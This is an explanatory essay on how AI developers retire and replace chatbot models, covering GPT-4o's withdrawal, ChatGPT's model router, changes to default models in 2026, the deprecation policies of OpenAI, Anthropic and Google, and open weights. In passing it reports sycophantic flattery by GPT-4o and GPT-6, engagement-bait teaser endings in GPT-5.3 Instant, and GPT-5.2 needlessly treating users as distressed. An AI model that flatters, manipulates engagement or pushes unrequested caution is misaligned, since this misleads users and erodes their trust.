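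On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and most use had moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI also argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 offered what GPT-4o's users had asked for, including settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use.

The 0.1% figure is a weaker reason to retire GPT-4o than it looks. It amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. OpenAI also seems to be counting all users, most of whom could not select GPT-4o because they didn't pay. If one user in 20 had access, the share would be 2% of those who could choose it, and even they had to select it over the default. A developer that hides an old model in a menu is partly responsible for the low use it then cites as a reason to retire the model. Still,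 even on the more generous count, only a very small share of users wanted GPT-4o enough to select it.

Those few cared a great deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that some had grown attached to the model. A month after the withdrawal, TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reported that they were still angry and that their anger had fed into a campaign to cancel ChatGPT, though the campaign began over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

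Usage figures can't show whether OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o for its remaining users. GPT-4o flattered people, and in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants came to like a model less but grew sadder each time they parted from it. The 0.1% may include both users who depended on GPT-4o in that way and users who simply wrote better stories with it. In its statement, OpenAI didn't give sycophancy or safety as a reason for the retirement.

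Business customers could still use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The model also remained in the API, but users who were attached to it in ChatGPT could not easily keep using the same version there. The API name for ChatGPT's version, "chatgpt-4o-latest", stopped working on 17 February, four days after GPT-4o left the app. The versions still available in the API were snapshots from 2024.

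OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A developer can therefore retire a model and still pass on some of its traits, if enough people complain about losing them.

### Automatic routing between models

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a *router*, software that sends each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The developer still chooses which models to offer, but the router selects among them millions of times a day, and a small change in its threshold can alter most users' experience.

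The router failed for part of GPT-5's launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" in Altman's words. Many people were therefore comparing GPT-4o with a GPT-5 that was not working properly. The backlash that Goldman (2025) describes in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* was partly about users losing control over which model they used. OpenAI soon let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

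The router did get more people to use reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, Altman said their use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI also used routing for safety. In autumn 2025, it sent conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models until it had updated the fast model to handle them equally well.

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped switching free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, to reasoning models automatically. They now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, unless they selected "Thinking" themselves. There are several explanations for the change:

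- **Choice.** OpenAI's release note, which Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes, gives the reason as "to maximise choice". But the same note tells users that they can "still" select Thinking, so the change seems to have removed an option without adding one.
- **Daily users.** The Decoder cites a source familiar with the situation, who said that the router had reduced the number of daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer.
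- **Cost.** Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* takes the view in its headline. Suppose a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one. If the share of reasoning answers rises from 1% to 7%, the average cost of an answer rises by half.

OpenAI also told Wired that it was responding to feedback from free and Go users.

Usage figures probably influenced the decision, although the only direct evidence is one anonymous source. The timing fits, because the change came less than three weeks before the end-of-year deadline that Nick Turley's October memo had set for increasing daily users by 5%. But OpenAI kept automatic switching for people on its more expensive plans, who presumably dislike waiting too, which suggests that cost mattered at least as much. Both were reasons for the same change, so OpenAI may never have had to choose between them.

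If the router was sending the right questions to the reasoning model, some free users now get faster but worse answers, which would not show up in figures for daily use or costs.

### Changes to ChatGPT's default model in 2026

OpenAI repeatedly revised or replaced its default model in 2026. In most cases, it described the improvement in more detail than the evidence that prompted the change.

| Date | Change | What prompted it |
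|---|---|---|
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant, with fewer caveats and a less preachy tone | Users' feedback on tone |
| 16 March | Fewer teaser-style endings in GPT-5.3 Instant | Probably users' complaints |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant, with fewer factual errors and emojis | Not stated, though OpenAI tested it on errors that users had flagged |
| 28 May | Fewer overlong and bullet-heavy answers in GPT-5.5 Instant | Not stated |
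| 24 June | Better grasp of users' aims and constraints in GPT-5.5 Instant | Not stated |
| 29 October | Shorter, less flattering answers from GPT-6 for free and Go users | Not stated |

GPT-5.2's replies often included phrases like "Stop. Take a breath" and "you're not broken" when nothing was wrong with the user, and some people reportedly cancelled their subscriptions over it, according to Data Phoenix. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks" and credits users' feedback for the changes in the new model. A model trained to respond carefully to distress may well start treating other users as if they were distressed too, and a test made up only of distressed users would not reveal this.

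GPT-5.3 Instant also had an annoying tendency to end answers with lines such as "You'll never believe…" or "I can tell you these three things that…". A TechRadar writer, who thought the phrases were meant to keep people talking, published instructions for suppressing them before OpenAI reduced them thirteen days after the model's launch.

The teasers resemble the unnecessary follow-up suggestion on Daniel Paleka's list of easy ways to retain users. If OpenAI picked the model because the teasers did well in an A/B test, that would be good evidence for his theory, but nobody outside the company knows whether that happened. A verbal habit can also spread by accident, as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins did. Either way, the teasers could plausibly have lengthened conversations, and OpenAI removed them.

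Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports that, in measurements OpenAI published, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer invented claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in fields such as medicine and law. It also made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

Flagged conversations are valuable because only a released model produces them, but they can make a new model seem better than the old one when it isn't. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question wrong half the time, and users flag only the wrong answers. If the same model answers the flagged questions again, it will get about half of them right. A developer can avoid being misled by having the old model answer the flagged questions again and comparing those answers with the new model's.

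The October update came three weeks after GPT-6 reached ordinary chats. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's notices, records that OpenAI left the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged. Those subscribers use a different version, so the free one may have flattered people more. It is a little discouraging that OpenAI still had to correct flattery after launch, eighteen months after HH, but it did so within weeks and announced the change.

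Free users got a new default model four times between March and October. None of the first three stayed the default for much longer than three months, which is too short to trace a harm that develops slowly to any one of them.

### Deprecation policies

A developer *deprecates* a model by announcing its retirement, and the model keeps working until a later shutdown date. The notice matters most to businesses that have built software on the model and have to test a replacement.

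| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice for main models in the API | At least 6 months | At least 60 days | Lists a retirement date well ahead, but often moves it |
| Notice for previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | No separate minimum | 2 weeks, according to ModelsLab |
| Promise to keep weights | None known | For at least the company's lifetime | None known |

OpenAI also promises at least three months' notice for specialised variants and image models, and reserves the right to give less for safety or legal compliance. It hasn't always kept to these periods. On 14 October 2026 it announced that the remaining GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice for what looks like a main model. A developer on OpenAI's community forum complained that this was "without required notice". The complaint seems justified, since OpenAI's list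 of shutdowns includes no safety or compliance reason.

These minimums apply to the API. In the ChatGPT app, the people most likely to be attached to a model's personality had the least time to prepare. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice for GPT-4o, 30 for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

Anthropic's minimum notice before retiring a model has become much shorter. An earlier version of its policy, *Model Deprecations*, promised six months, and users of Claude Opus 3 got slightly more. The current version, *Model deprecations*, promises 60 days, and users of Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 in November 2026. Anthropic does tell customers the earliest possible retirement date for each active model. Claude Fable 5, for instance, will stay available until at least June 2027, a year after its launch.

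Google Cloud has also set retirement dates about a year after release. *Model versions and lifecycle* gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, released on 5 February 2025, a retirement date of 5 February 2026. But Google tends to postpone retirements. It first planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on 17 June 2026. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a worried customer pointed out that the models' successors were still previews. In April, Google moved the date to 16 October.

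Google's products can also list different retirement information for the same model. In September, a customer asked in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* why Google Cloud listed an October retirement for the model when the Gemini API listed no shutdown date. Postponing a retirement helps customers who are slow to switch models, but those who rushed to meet the first deadline have wasted some effort.

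### Cost, safety and demand

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. An unpopular model is expensive because the developer has to keep its weights loaded on processors even when nobody is using it. Suppose the smallest workable installation costs $5,000 a day and can answer a million requests in that time. At full use, each answer costs half a cent. If demand falls to 10,000 requests a day, each answer costs 50 cents.

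Storing a model's weights costs far less than running it. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any it uses heavily inside the company from now on, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories, though he also wanted some form of public access. OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, so it must also keep some retired weights, but this commercial offer doesn't commit it to preserving them.

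Anthropic also writes a report on each model it deprecates and interviews the model about its retirement. A model's statements about its own preferences are weak evidence that it has any, since training shapes everything it says. But the interviews require few resources, and Anthropic thinks retirement may pose risks to models' welfare as well as to safety.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic still kept it available to paying users and gave it a weekly newsletter. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* lists user demand among the company's reasons. Anthropic has made this exception for one model and hopes to make others available again at some point.

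Safety can be a reason to retire an old model or to keep it available. A developer may want to withdraw a model because its successor is safer, the reason OpenAI gives for its retirements in general. But researchers who want to know whether models are becoming more honest or more flattering need the old ones for comparison. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback of retiring models. Limited access for researchers would preserve most of the scientific value without exposing the public to an outdated model.

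### Why open weights cannot be withdrawn

A developer can replace or retire a model for every user only if it controls the computers on which the model runs. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone could download and run on their own machines. If OpenAI found a serious fault in them, it could take down the files and publish a corrected version, but it could not delete the copies others had already made or force anyone to install the correction.

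A developer of open models also learns less after launch, because it doesn't see conversations on other people's machines. It couldn't notice a rise in content flags, as OpenAI did with o4-mini. Tests before release therefore have to be stricter for an open model, particularly tests for the misuse of dangerous skills, because users can also remove safeguards by training the weights further.

On the other hand, a company can't take an open model away from people who depend on it. Businesses don't have to switch models on the developer's schedule, and researchers can repeat an experiment years later. Anyone who has grown fond of Llama 4 Maverick can keep it as long as they have a computer that will run it.
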